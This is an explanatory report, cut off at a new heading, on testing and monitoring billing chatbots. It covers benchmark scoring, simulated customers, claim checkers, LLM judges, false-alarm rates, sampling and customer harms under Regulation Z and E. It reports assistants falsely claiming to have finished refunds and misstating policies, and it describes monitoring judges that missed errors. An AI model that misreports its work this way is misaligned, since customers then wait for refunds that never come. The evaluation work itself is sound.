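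In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its index with 657 private workflows from finance, support and other departments, and it may not have run the newest models on the banking test since. On the new test, GPT-6 Astra met 68.5% of the objectives on average, with a workflow scored as zero if the model broke a safety rule. It completed only 41.6% of workflows in full without a violation. An assistant that cancels the right subscription but doesn't issue the refund would get partial credit on such a test, though the customer would still be owed the money.

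A bank could not offer customers an assistant that failed half of their requests, but most billing questions need far fewer tool calls than the average task in this test, which takes 9.5 and can fail because of a single mistake. A model that completes 51.3% of tasks would be getting about 93% of its calls right if every call were equally likely to succeed, independently of the others. This is only a rough estimate, since real mistakes tend to occur together and an everyday balance lookup should be easier than the average call in the test.

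Voice agents do worse than text assistants. In Sierra's tests from March 2026, voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks over a clean line, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Text models completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. The most common problem came early in the call, when the agent misheard a name or email address and could not confirm who the customer was, a failure that is obvious to someone calling about a bill.

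### Scores when the model has the right documents

To test whether models failed the banking tasks because they couldn't find the right pages, Shi and colleagues gave them exactly the documents that each task required. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only 39.7% of the tasks, and 26.8% in all four attempts. When it had to search, its best score was 24.7%. Finding documents was therefore a large part of the problem, but most of the failures remained when models didn't have to search.

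When given all of the bank's documents, models scored about 12% at best, much worse than when given the right ones. With no documents, they averaged about 2%, all from two tasks in which the bank has no answer and the assistant should not invent one. Only these two of the 97 tasks test this, so a model could score well overall while still guessing at fees that no document mentions.

These models date from before March 2026, and newer ones would probably do better with the same documents. The task was also harder than answering questions from a page, because the assistant had to act on what it read.

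### Getting the same task right every time

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. The measure pass^k is the probability that an assistant completes the same task correctly in all of *k* separate attempts. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

In practice, nobody knows the true success rate. Testers run a task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

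pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The score for the whole test is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose the company asks its assistant the late-fee question ten times and gets nine correct answers. For *k* = 8, the estimate is C(9, 8) ÷ C(10, 8) = 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. It is this low because most of the possible groups of eight include the one wrong answer. The estimate is right on average. An assistant with a true success rate of 90% will get all ten answers right about 35% of the time, nine right about 39% of the time, and eight right about 19% of the time. The estimates in those cases are 100%, 20% and 2%. Weighted by how often they occur, they come to 43%, which is the assistant's true chance of answering correctly eight times out of eight.

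Comparing pass^k with the single-attempt score also shows whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance on every banking task, it would complete only 2% of them four times in a row. It actually completed 20.6%, so it must get some tasks right nearly always and others wrong nearly always. This makes it easier to manage than an assistant that occasionally fails at everything, because a company can find the kinds of questions it consistently gets wrong and send them to a person.

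Only the single-attempt rate matters to a customer who asks once. A low pass^k matters more for fairness, because two customers with identical bills could get different answers about the same fee.

### Right actions with wrong sentences

A test that checks only the database can pass a wrong answer to a billing question. If a customer asks "Will I be charged a late fee if I pay now?", neither the correct answer nor a wrong "No fee will apply" changes the database, so both would pass. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, warn about this kind of false pass, in which a checker counts an unchanged database as success. Many billing questions are requests for information, and a database check is close to useless for them unless the test also checks the reply.

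An assistant can also take the correct action but tell the customer something false. For example, it might properly refund a $10 fee but say that the money will arrive tomorrow, when the policy allows ten days. Cao and colleagues looked for such problems in τ-bench runs that had passed. They used a language model to check whether the assistant had followed the rules, stated them accurately, reported records faithfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

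Between 27% and 78% of the passing runs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and the type of company. When Cao and colleagues excluded those runs, GPT-5's success rate in the shop fell from 79% to 58%, and its pass^4 fell from 0.58 to 0.24. Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, and its mistakes included wrong sums in refund calculations. The researchers read all 131 of the suspect airline runs and agreed with the language model's judgments on about 94% of them.

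Not all procedural violations would matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that 48 of 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke at least one procedural rule despite a perfect score. But the most common violation across that model's runs was writing to the customer and making a tool call in the same message, which the instructions forbade. This is harmless unless the message announces a result too early, which can mislead the customer. A company that wants to know how often its assistant misstates a fee has to count those errors separately.

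Failed runs also differ in seriousness, though the headline score counts them all the same. In Advani's collection, the assistant ended almost half of the failed airline and shop runs, or about one in ten of all runs in those two settings, by claiming to have completed the request. In telecoms, only 3% of failures ended this way, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result. A customer wrongly told that a refund is on its way will wait for it, instead of trying another route as they could if the assistant had said it couldn't process the refund.

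Checkers also fail assistants that did nothing wrong. Three experts working with Vaghasiya and colleagues read 496 runs from four tests of tool use, including τ²-bench, and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. Some answer keys were wrong, and some checkers accepted only one of several valid routes. Others looked for an exact string of text in the reply, so they might fail an assistant for writing "$90" instead of "$90.00". When the researchers ran the same setup 23 times on one test, which uses a language model as its grader, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of the researchers work for a company and present their own test as a remedy, but Sierra has also had to correct expected answers in the airline, shop and telecoms tasks.

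### Testing whether assistants follow company procedures

A company may care about the steps an assistant takes as well as the result, for example if it must verify a customer's identity before discussing a bill. Balaji and colleagues tested this in *Beyond IVR* (IVR stands for interactive voice response, or phone menus). A language model drafted procedures for ten kinds of business as flow charts, in which each box is a task, such as checking a credit score, and the result decides which box comes next. Five contact-centre agents reviewed the charts and unanimously approved only four. The researchers used three of those, for online shopping, loans and telecoms.

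The researchers then traced every path through each chart and turned the paths into test conversations, adding versions in which a tool fails or the customer lacks a necessary detail and the assistant should go no further. Step-by-step guidance helped all four models, not only GPT-4o:

| Model | Average score with the whole procedure | Average score with one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
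| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

The small, cheap GPT-4o mini did better with step-by-step guidance than GPT-4o did without it. The software around a model can matter more than the model itself, so a public ranking of models may be less useful for predicting an assistant's performance than a company expects. The advantage from guidance may be smaller for current models, which follow long instructions better.

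An unnecessary lookup lowers the score as much as a skipped credit check, so a score of 0.717 does not mean that 28% of customers would have received bad service. With step-by-step guidance, GPT-4o mini even scored higher when a tool failed (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718), probably because stopping early left it fewer steps to get wrong.

### Mistakes by simulated customers

A simulated customer can invalidate a test by departing from its instructions. In the experiments by Balaji and colleagues, GPT-4o played the customers. Some invented details, and others ended the conversation before the assistant could finish the procedure. Suppose a test gives the customer no applicant number, to see whether the assistant will stop. If the customer makes one up, the assistant may reasonably continue, and the scoring program will mark it down for doing so.

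Errors by the simulated customer can also help the assistant pass a test. Cao and colleagues noticed that the customer sometimes agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the assistant had no chance to act. Some of these runs passed by accident.

Simulated customers seem to make serious errors fairly rarely in newer tests. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer service expertise review 194 conversations from the simulated bank. The reviewers found errors that could prevent success in four, or about 2%. That rate hardly matters when models fail half of the tasks, but it would be a serious problem for a company trying to confirm that its assistant is wrong less than 1% of the time, because the simulated customers could cause more failures than the assistant.

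Even a simulated customer who follows every instruction is easier to serve than many real ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers do not vary in expertise as real people do, or write as colloquially or ambiguously. A real customer might ask about "the charge from last time" without saying which charge. Simulated customers are most useful for testing long conversations, where the next message depends on the assistant's last reply. To test how an assistant answers a single question about a fee, a company can use real questions from its customers.

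### How a company could build its own billing test

A sensible test would begin with a random sample of recent billing support tickets. The company should remove personal details but not correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing information. The sample should include questions that went to human agents, because a test made only of questions an old chatbot resolved will be too easy.

The correct answers for a test should come from the system of record and the current policy rather than from agents' old replies, which may contain mistakes. Because balances change, the company has to save a copy of each account as it was when the customer asked, and give the assistant that copy with the original date and time. The billing program can calculate any fees, and a person should check some of the results against the written rules so that mistakes in the answer key aren't mistaken for the assistant's.

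The test also needs questions that the assistant cannot answer. The company could temporarily remove the page with the 5 p.m. cut-off, or ask about a hardship discount that isn't in any of its documents. The assistant should then say that the information is missing or transfer the customer to a person.

Results should show correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single accuracy score hides the trade-off between them. For example, if one assistant answered 290 of 300 answerable questions and got six wrong, while another answered 200 and got one wrong, the first would help 284 customers and the second 199, but the first would give six times as many wrong answers. Which is better depends on how quickly customers who get no answer can reach a person and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

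Random tickets will contain few payments made within minutes of a deadline, so someone has to write those cases. With the invented company's rules (a three-day grace period and a cut-off at 5 p.m. Eastern on business days), a useful set might include:

| Due date | Payment received | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15 March 2027 | 18 March, 1:59 p.m. Pacific | No fee | Treating the whole last day as late |
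| Monday 15 March | 18 March, 2:01 p.m. Pacific | $10 fee | Ignoring the cut-off or the time zone |
| Wednesday 17 March | Saturday 20 March, 10 a.m. Eastern | $10 fee | Missing that a Saturday payment counts on Monday |
| Tuesday 9 March | 12 March, 21:30 Coordinated Universal Time | No fee | Using the summer offset before the clocks change |
| Monday 15 March | 18 March, 21:30 Coordinated Universal Time | $10 fee | Using the winter offset after the clocks change |

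Writing such cases can expose problems in the policy itself. The customer in the third row paid within the three-day grace period but still owes a fee, which the company may not have intended.

The company should also ask each question in several wordings and run each wording more than once. "Am I late?" and "If I send the $80 this afternoon, do I still owe extra?" should get the same answer for the same account. The repeated runs are used to calculate pass^k, and the company should look into any question whose answers vary, even if most of them are right.

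A program can grade amounts and dates if it accepts different ways of writing them. A person or a language model has to check the rest of the reply for unauthorised promises or false statements about rules. The graders also need checking.

The company should run the test again whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions, the search software or a policy. After a policy change it must update the answer key first, or an assistant that still follows the old rule will pass. Keeping some questions away from the people who tune the assistant also helps, because they may otherwise fix those answers without improving the rest. Public tests have had a similar problem. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a university leaderboard, removed one set of results in December 2025 because the assistant's worked examples included questions from the test.

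### How many questions are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves less than one might think. If an assistant gives wrong answers at a rate *p*, the probability that it makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

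If a chatbot answers all 300 questions in a test correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. A company that handles 100,000 billing questions a month could therefore see no errors in its test and still send out 1,000 wrong answers a month. With one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three, to about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 test questions without an error.

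These limits apply to the overall error rate. If only 15 of the 300 questions concern refund deadlines, a perfect score on those 15 is consistent with an error rate of up to 18% on that subject. A company that worries most about refund deadlines should include many more questions about them in its test and report the result separately.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what customers will ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each is not equivalent to asking 300 different questions, because an assistant that misunderstands a rule will probably answer incorrectly all ten times. The hand-written deadline cases do not belong in the overall rate because they are much harder than average. A sample of old tickets also won't cover fees that the company introduces later.

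A test before launch can rule out a bad assistant with fairly few questions. Most companies would reject one that gave ten wrong answers in the first 100. A test can also show that the error rate on common questions is below about 1%. Showing that an assistant almost never makes a mistake would require thousands of carefully checked answers.

Small tests are even worse at detecting changes in the error rate. Suppose a new model raises the rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 2,300 separate questions for each version. If it has only 300, it can still ask both versions the same questions and have someone read every answer that changed.

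## Whether monitoring catches wrong answers in live service

Testing an assistant on a few hundred questions can miss a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, and later changes to a rule, a help page or the model can introduce new faults. Companies therefore also check answers in live service. Checking a reply before it goes out can prevent harm, but the customer has to wait. A later check can take longer and use evidence that did not exist during the chat, such as the customer's next bill.

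### Checks before the customer sees a reply

Suppose the customer with the $80 bill asks on Tuesday 16 March how long they can wait to pay. The search finds the outdated help page with the five-day grace period, and the assistant drafts this reply: "Your $80 bill was due on 15 March. You can pay until 20 March without a late fee." In fact, the payment has to arrive by 5 p.m. Eastern on 18 March.

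A claim check splits the draft into statements that can each be true or false. In this example, the statements are that the bill is for $80, that it was due on 15 March, that the grace period lasts five days and that a payment on 20 March avoids the fee. A language model compares each statement with the retrieved text and account data, and the software removes or rewrites any that lack support. Splitting the draft makes it harder to miss one wrong statement among several correct ones. But this draft would pass, because the old page supports the five-day grace period.

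A wider search might help. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) gives its checker twice as many documents as the chatbot used, mainly to reduce false alarms. In this case, the extra documents might include the current page, so the checker could detect the contradiction.

The software can also compare every amount and date in the draft with the system of record. The $80 and the due date match, but no record contains 20 March because the assistant calculated that date. To check it, the company needs a program that applies the current rules, and if it had one, it could have the assistant use the program's result.

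Another approach is to estimate how confident the model is and have it abstain or hand off below a set threshold. The software can ask the model to rate its own confidence, or generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Pesaranghader and Li describe a measure of disagreement called semantic entropy. The software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

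where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If eight out of ten answers give 20 March and two give 18 March, *H* is about 0.50. If all ten agree, *H* is zero. A company could hand off any question with a value above 0.3, for example.

Comparing repeated answers doesn't catch an error that the model makes every time. An assistant that reads the old page ten times will probably answer "20 March" ten times. A model's confidence ratings can also be unreliable. Pesaranghader and Li give an example in which answers with an average confidence of 92% are right only 75% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, those answers would reach customers, and a quarter of them would be wrong. It is safer to grade a sample of real answers and set the threshold at the confidence level where enough of them are correct.

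According to Gupta and colleagues, Nubank's assistants also hand off when they cannot retrieve the data they need or when a question falls outside their written procedures. These conditions are useful because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

### Error rates before and after a check

Companies that use these checks publish little about how well they work. DoorDash, a food delivery company, claims one of the largest improvements. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's assistant, which answers delivery workers' questions. In-house software first measures how similar each draft answer is to the help article. If they are not similar enough, a language model checks whether the article supports the draft and whether the draft fits the conversation and follows company policy. The engineers had tried a more sophisticated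 check, but it was too slow and expensive.

They write that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't explain how they counted either problem or how common each was at the start. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. The similarity test also seems poorly suited to billing, because "you have five days to pay" closely resembles "you have three days to pay."

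*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports another 90% reduction at DoorDash. This time the engineers replaced the mass of raw records in the model's input with a short, structured summary of the case. They measured the reduction in simulated conversations and write that it "carried over into production", but again they don't give the rates.

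*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) counts errors in a medical system, not a customer-service one. The system's first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. A checker compared each claim with five short passages, and the system corrected the claims that failed. Afterwards, 32 final answers (1.7%) still contained real errors. The check therefore removed most errors, even though only 45% to 51% of the checker's objections were right.

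Anaokar and colleagues compared several versions of a chatbot for consumer complaints in India, built on a small model from 2024. With carefully worded instructions but no check, the chatbot produced 0.77 hallucinations per reply. A claim-by-claim check reduced this to 0.59, and having the model review and edit the whole draft reduced it to 0.45. Checking the reply in some way may therefore matter more than splitting it into claims. These figures come from about 30 simulated chats per version, and the researchers counted hallucinations with their own detector, which raises many false alarms.

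Error rates in real use vary widely. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, estimate that 21.9% of answers from a financial chatbot in South Korea contained hallucinations. In an internal field test, human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts then examined 434 of the faulty answers and found hallucinations in 224. The estimate assumes that the other faulty answers contained hallucinations at the same rate. Assessors at T-Tech found unsupported claims in only 0.6% of its assistant's answers during a trial. The two companies used different definitions, and the South Korean one counted needless refusals to answer as hallucinations, which made up 5% of its total.

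The South Korean experts also classified each hallucination by type. Only 22 of the 224 were wrong numbers, while 73 were invented details and 65 were answers to questions that the documents did not settle. Checking amounts against the system of record is easy and worthwhile, but it would probably have caught only a small share of these errors.

### Tests of error detectors

Researchers test detectors on answers that people have already labelled. They usually report precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged). The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

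In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) describe a test from the contact-centre software company Cresta. It pairs 410 invented customer calls with statements about them, such as that a customer chose a dental plan because it covered a specific dentist. Sixty-five of the statements are false. The researchers tested 17 models as judges, ten times each with up to four sets of instructions, and OpenAI's o1 did best.

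These scores probably overstate how well a judge would do on real conversations, partly because the researchers removed ambiguous cases. The human labellers' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.28 at first. Written guidelines raised it to 0.58, and it reached 0.82 only after the ambiguous cases were removed. FECT also differs from live billing chat because its statements are about what happened in a call, and a judge needs only the transcript to check them. To check an answer about a late fee, a judge also needs the company's rules and the customer's account.

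HalluDetect is closer to live monitoring because it looks for errors in a chatbot's replies to users. It was tested on 115 conversations between legal experts and the Indian consumer-complaints chatbot, with about seven exchanges each. The detector summarises the conversation, searches for documents, lists suspicious statements and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. It drops statements rated below 4, such as a polite offer of further help that no document mentions.

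With GPT-4o mini, HalluDetect found 94% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of its flags were right. Two older detectors found slightly more, but fewer than a third of their flags were right. HalluDetect wrongly flagged an email address that the user had given earlier in the chat, and it missed an incorrect street address for an Air India office. Human reviewers started from the detector's output and added the errors it had missed. They may have overlooked some, which would make the 94% figure too high. The conversations were about consumer law, and the detector had no customer accounts to check answers against.

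K-FinHallu has the most relevant subject matter. Cho and colleagues generated conversations from real South Korean financial documents and inserted errors into half of the 808 test cases.

| Test and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FECT, o1 (Shin and colleagues) | 88% | 83% | 0.86 |
| HalluDetect, GPT-4o mini (Anaokar and colleagues) | 54% | 94% | 0.69 |
| K-FinHallu, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Cho and colleagues) | 88% | 84% | 0.86 |

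All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A small model that Cho and colleagues trained on similar errors was better than GPT-5 at distinguishing between good answers, hallucinations and refusals.

The leading models had particular trouble judging replies in which the assistant correctly declined to answer, and often marked them as mistakes. A company that adjusts its assistant to score well with such a model could end up training it to guess.

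### False alarms when errors are rare

Half of the K-FinHallu test cases contain errors. Errors should be much rarer in live service, so a larger share of a detector's flags would be false alarms, even if it judged both right and wrong answers as accurately as it did in the test.

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and 1% of them are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

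| | Wrong answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the detector's 5,750 flags, or about 14%, mark real errors, and it misses another 200 errors. Judging by the K-FinHallu scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 11% of the good answers. If it did so in a service where 1% of answers were wrong, only about 7% of its flags would be right.

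The detector in the example could still be very useful. If the company holds back every flagged reply and passes the question to a human agent, the error rate among the replies it sends falls from 1% to about 0.2%. This adds 5,750 handoffs, which would take about 480 hours of staff time a month at five minutes each. The extra work is reasonable for answers about refund deadlines, but probably not for questions about opening hours.

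A second detector could reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to flag an answer would catch 640 real errors and raise about 250 false alarms. Of the flags, 72% would be right, but the company would miss 360 errors instead of 200. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, especially if they read the same documents, so the second would help less.

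The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the assistant is getting worse. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give the relationship between the two:

share flagged = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

Here *p* is the true error rate, *s* is the share of wrong answers the detector flags, and *f* is the share of good answers it flags. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, flags rise only from 5,750 to 6,500, and a busy team could easily attribute that increase to chance.

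A company can rearrange the formula to estimate the true error rate, but the result depends heavily on *f*. If 5.75% of answers are flagged, the estimate is 1% when *f* is 5% and 2.3% when *f* is 4%. So the company needs people to check many unflagged answers as well as flagged ones.

### LLM judges after the conversation

After a conversation ends, an LLM judge can read all of it, together with the documents and account data the assistant used. Speed matters less at this stage, but a monthly review would still be too late to correct the wrong "20 March" answer. If a judge finds the error overnight, the company can warn the customer on 17 March, a day before the real deadline.

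Luo and Gao of Meta audited judges that assess assistants for businesses. They subtract *f* from *s* to get a "net detection rate", which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad conversations equally often. The detector in the example above scores 0.75. One set of judges had been in service for over a year when Meta first audited it against carefully reviewed human labels. It scored −0.02, no better than chance, at spotting conversations in which the assistant itself had failed, although the measures for its individual parts had all looked acceptable.

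Later audits put the score at 0.55, after the team revised the judges and the reviewer guidelines. People working with the judge's help scored 0.61. But the judge did better than they did at spotting cases where the business had not supplied the necessary information, scoring 0.69 to their 0.55. This suggests judges may be good at finding the kind of gap that causes the wrong late-fee answer, provided they can search all the company's documents.

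Combining people and judges worked best in a separate comparison. For two assistants, the combination was right about whether the customer's task was complete in about 82% of conversations, compared with 75% to 76% for the judge alone and 68% to 75% for people alone. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so part of the difference could be chance.

A judge can also find a problem without alerting anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore, using generated conversations that included many difficult situations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic quality gate meant to stop bad versions did not fail any of the 100.

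The judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its form had scores only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalising the reply. It had no field for a wrong order or a missing confirmation, so nearly all such notes ended up under brand tone. The gate did not use these scores and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge also tended to miss wrong totals, because finding them required comparing the reply with the customer's cart. A judge of billing answers therefore needs a specific question about each kind of error that matters, and any failure it finds has to be reported to someone who can act on it.

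LLM judges can do better than people on narrower tasks. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge built on GPT-4o assessed 522 summaries of support cases. It outperformed human annotators on almost every measure, according to an expert auditor's labels, and worked about 15 times faster. This task was easier than checking an answer about a bill because all the evidence the judge needed was in the conversation.

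Even a judge with a narrow task needs testing. One of Nubank's judges checked whether the assistant had verified the customer's information. With its first, handwritten instructions, it was right 69% of the time, less often than if it had always given the most common verdict (78%). Automatic revision of the instructions raised its accuracy to 89%, though the test set had only about 27 conversations. After revision, four judges had accuracies between 73% and 89%.

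In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), people verify the answers that a judge flags as hallucinations, while other language models verify those it passes. If both the judge and the other models miss an error, the wrong answer becomes a training example of a good reply. People should therefore read some of the answers that every model has approved.

### Human review of random samples

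A random sample of all answers shows people what the automatic checks miss. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, a review of 500 random answers will contain no example of it with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The company therefore has about a 61% chance of missing the fault entirely, even though it affects 100 of its 100,000 answers that month.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of missing the fault in a review of 500 rises to about 67%. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In most cases where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

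Reviewers are much more likely to catch a fault if they sample the kinds of answers where it occurs. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 1,000 overall, but only answers to questions asked close to a payment deadline, which make up 1% of the total. It then affects one in ten of those answers, and a random sample of 30 of them has about a 96% chance of including a faulty one. The company still needs the general sample, because it cannot target faults that nobody has thought of.

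It also helps if reviewers don't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. At Meta, a person and the judge assess each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. The company uses these disagreements to correct labels, guidelines or the judge.

### What customers do next

Customers' later behaviour can reveal errors that no reviewer read, but each signal misses some of them:

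| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another contact within a few days | Answers that were unhelpful or obviously wrong | Customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up |
| A complaint | Errors that the customer discovered | The many customers who don't complain |
| A fee that staff later reverse | Wrong answers about charges | Customers who paid the fee anyway; it also includes waivers for other reasons |
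| A payment dispute through the customer's bank | Broken promises about refunds or cancellations | Small sums and missed deadlines; it also includes fraud |

The most useful check may be to compare what the assistant wrote with what the company then did. For example, a program could search for customers whom the assistant told they would owe no late fee but who were charged one on the next bill. This would find the error even if nobody complained. A wrongly refused refund creates no such mismatch, so the company would have to recheck a sample of refusals against its refund rules.

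The containment rate is much less informative because the company records a success when a customer leaves without asking for a person. A customer wrongly told "you can pay until 20 March" may thank the assistant, give it five stars and leave.

Judging an assistant by its containment rate can reward guessing. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about late fees, and the documents do not answer 200 of the questions. A cautious assistant answers 800 correctly and hands off the other 200, so its containment rate is 80%. Another assistant guesses on those 200 and gets half of them wrong. If 20 of the 100 misled customers become suspicious and ask for a person, its rate is 98%, but 80 customers leave with a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise customer satisfaction by sending hard cases to people, at the cost of a lower self-service rate. A company that tracks only containment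 would have a reason not to do this.

CraftedStays used Intercom's assistant, Fin, to answer customers. According to the company's *When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers*, Fin's dashboard showed that it had resolved 84.5% of the conversations it handled over 60 days in late 2025 and early 2026, but the company's own analysis of the same period put the figure at 11%. Staff had noticed Fin giving customers confident but wrong instructions. This is one dissatisfied Intercom customer's account, and the 11% figure depends on what the company counted as resolved, but other companies could easily run the same check by reading a sample of their own "resolved" chats.

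### After the company confirms an error

Once someone confirms that the assistant has given a wrong answer, the company should stop it from giving that answer again. If the assistant quoted the old five-day grace period, the company can temporarily send questions about late payments to human agents or answer them with approved text. It should then take down the old page and ask the assistant the question again in several wordings, because the same mistake may appear in another document. The company should also give human agents the correction.

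The company then has to find everyone who received the wrong answer. A search for the exact sentence will miss many of them, because the model words each reply differently. Searching for every conversation in which the software retrieved the old page works better. The company can do this only if it has kept the retrieved passages, the model version and the results of tool calls along with each reply. Nubank logs the inputs and outputs of every tool call and masks sensitive details.

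Suppose the search finds 3,000 conversations, and a closer look shows 400 customers received a wrong deadline. The company should first contact those whose real deadline has not passed, because they can still avoid the fee. A program can then check the others' bills. If 90 of them paid after the real deadline but before the date the assistant gave, and were charged $10 each, the company can return $900 without waiting for complaints. It should also reverse any consequences of the fee, such as interest. The remaining customers lost no money this time but still need a correction, or they may rely on the wrong date next month.

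Finally, the company should add the case to its test set, along with versions that use different wordings and dates. DoorDash's engineers add newly discovered problems to tests that run whenever someone changes the assistant's instructions, and a failed test blocks the change. DoorDash can now run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* (2026) introduced similar tools that let companies using Fin test a change before, during and after its release.

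Nubank first releases new versions to between 1% and 5% of customers. This limits the harm from a bad change but can easily miss a rare fault. If a chatbot gave 100,000 answers a month, a new version handling 1% of them would give only 1,000, and a fault affecting one answer in 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of not appearing that month.

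## What wrong answers cost customers, compared with human service

A fault that makes one chatbot answer in a thousand wrong can cost each misled customer $10 or a month's rent, depending on what they asked. A chatbot leaves customers worse off only if its mistakes harm them more than the mistakes and delays of the service it replaced.

### What customers can lose

| Harm | Example | Can the company undo it? |
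|---|---|---|
| Money spent | A traveller buys a full-price ticket because a chatbot wrongly promises a later refund, as happened to an Air Canada passenger | Yes, by paying the difference |
| Refund forgone | A customer keeps unwanted shoes after reading that the return period has ended | Yes, but the customer rarely asks |
| Late fee | A customer pays at 3 p.m. because "your grace period runs through today" | Yes, usually in minutes |
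| Missed payment | An assistant wrongly confirms that the rent has gone out | Only partly, because the landlord may already have charged a fee |
| Lapsed right | A dispute letter arrives after the legal deadline | Sometimes, if the company agrees to waive the deadline |
| Lost time | A customer spends an hour repeating the same question | No, though it can pay compensation |
| Lost trust | A customer ignores the assistant's correct answers too | Slowly |

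The direction of an error in a date matters as well as its size. A customer who is given a payment date three days too early loses very little by paying sooner, but one who relies on a date three days too late gets a fee. With refunds, an error in either direction can cost the customer the whole amount, because customers who think they have longer than they do will miss the deadline, and those who think it has passed won't apply. A company could have its assistant give payment dates slightly early for safety, but doing the same with refund deadlines would turn away people with valid claims.

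### How a wrong deadline can cost a legal right

US credit card customers can dispute billing errors under Regulation Z, a federal rule (CFPB, *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*). These errors include unauthorised charges, goods that never arrived, payments the card issuer failed to credit and arithmetic mistakes. A late fee caused by a chatbot's wrong answer is not clearly included, because the issuer may have calculated the fee correctly.

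After receiving a valid notice, the issuer generally has to acknowledge it within 30 days and settle the matter within two complete billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until the matter is settled, the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report the customer as delinquent for withholding it. If the issuer doesn't follow this procedure, it generally has to credit the disputed amount.

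The customer gets this protection only if the issuer receives the notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. Suppose an issuer sends a statement on 1 March 2027 with a $240 charge for a chair that never arrived, so the notice has to reach the issuer by 30 April. On 20 April the customer asks the issuer's chatbot how long is left, and it answers that customers have 90 days. The customer's letter arrives on 10 May, ten days late.

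The issuer then no longer has to investigate the dispute under this procedure or stop asking for the $240. The customer might still get the money back from the shop, from an agent who chooses to help, or through other rights in Regulation Z.

An assistant could quote the 60-day limit correctly and still mislead the customer. The period runs from the first statement that shows the error, so someone who counts from the latest statement may be a month late. The letter also has to arrive within the 60 days, so posting it on the last day is too late, and it must go to the address the issuer gives for such notices.

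Regulation E, which also has a 60-day limit, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a bank account. If a customer reports an error after that limit, the bank does not have to follow the usual procedure, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. For an unauthorised transfer, however, the bank must still apply separate limits on the customer's liability before it can make them bear the loss.

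### Whether telling a chatbot counts as notice

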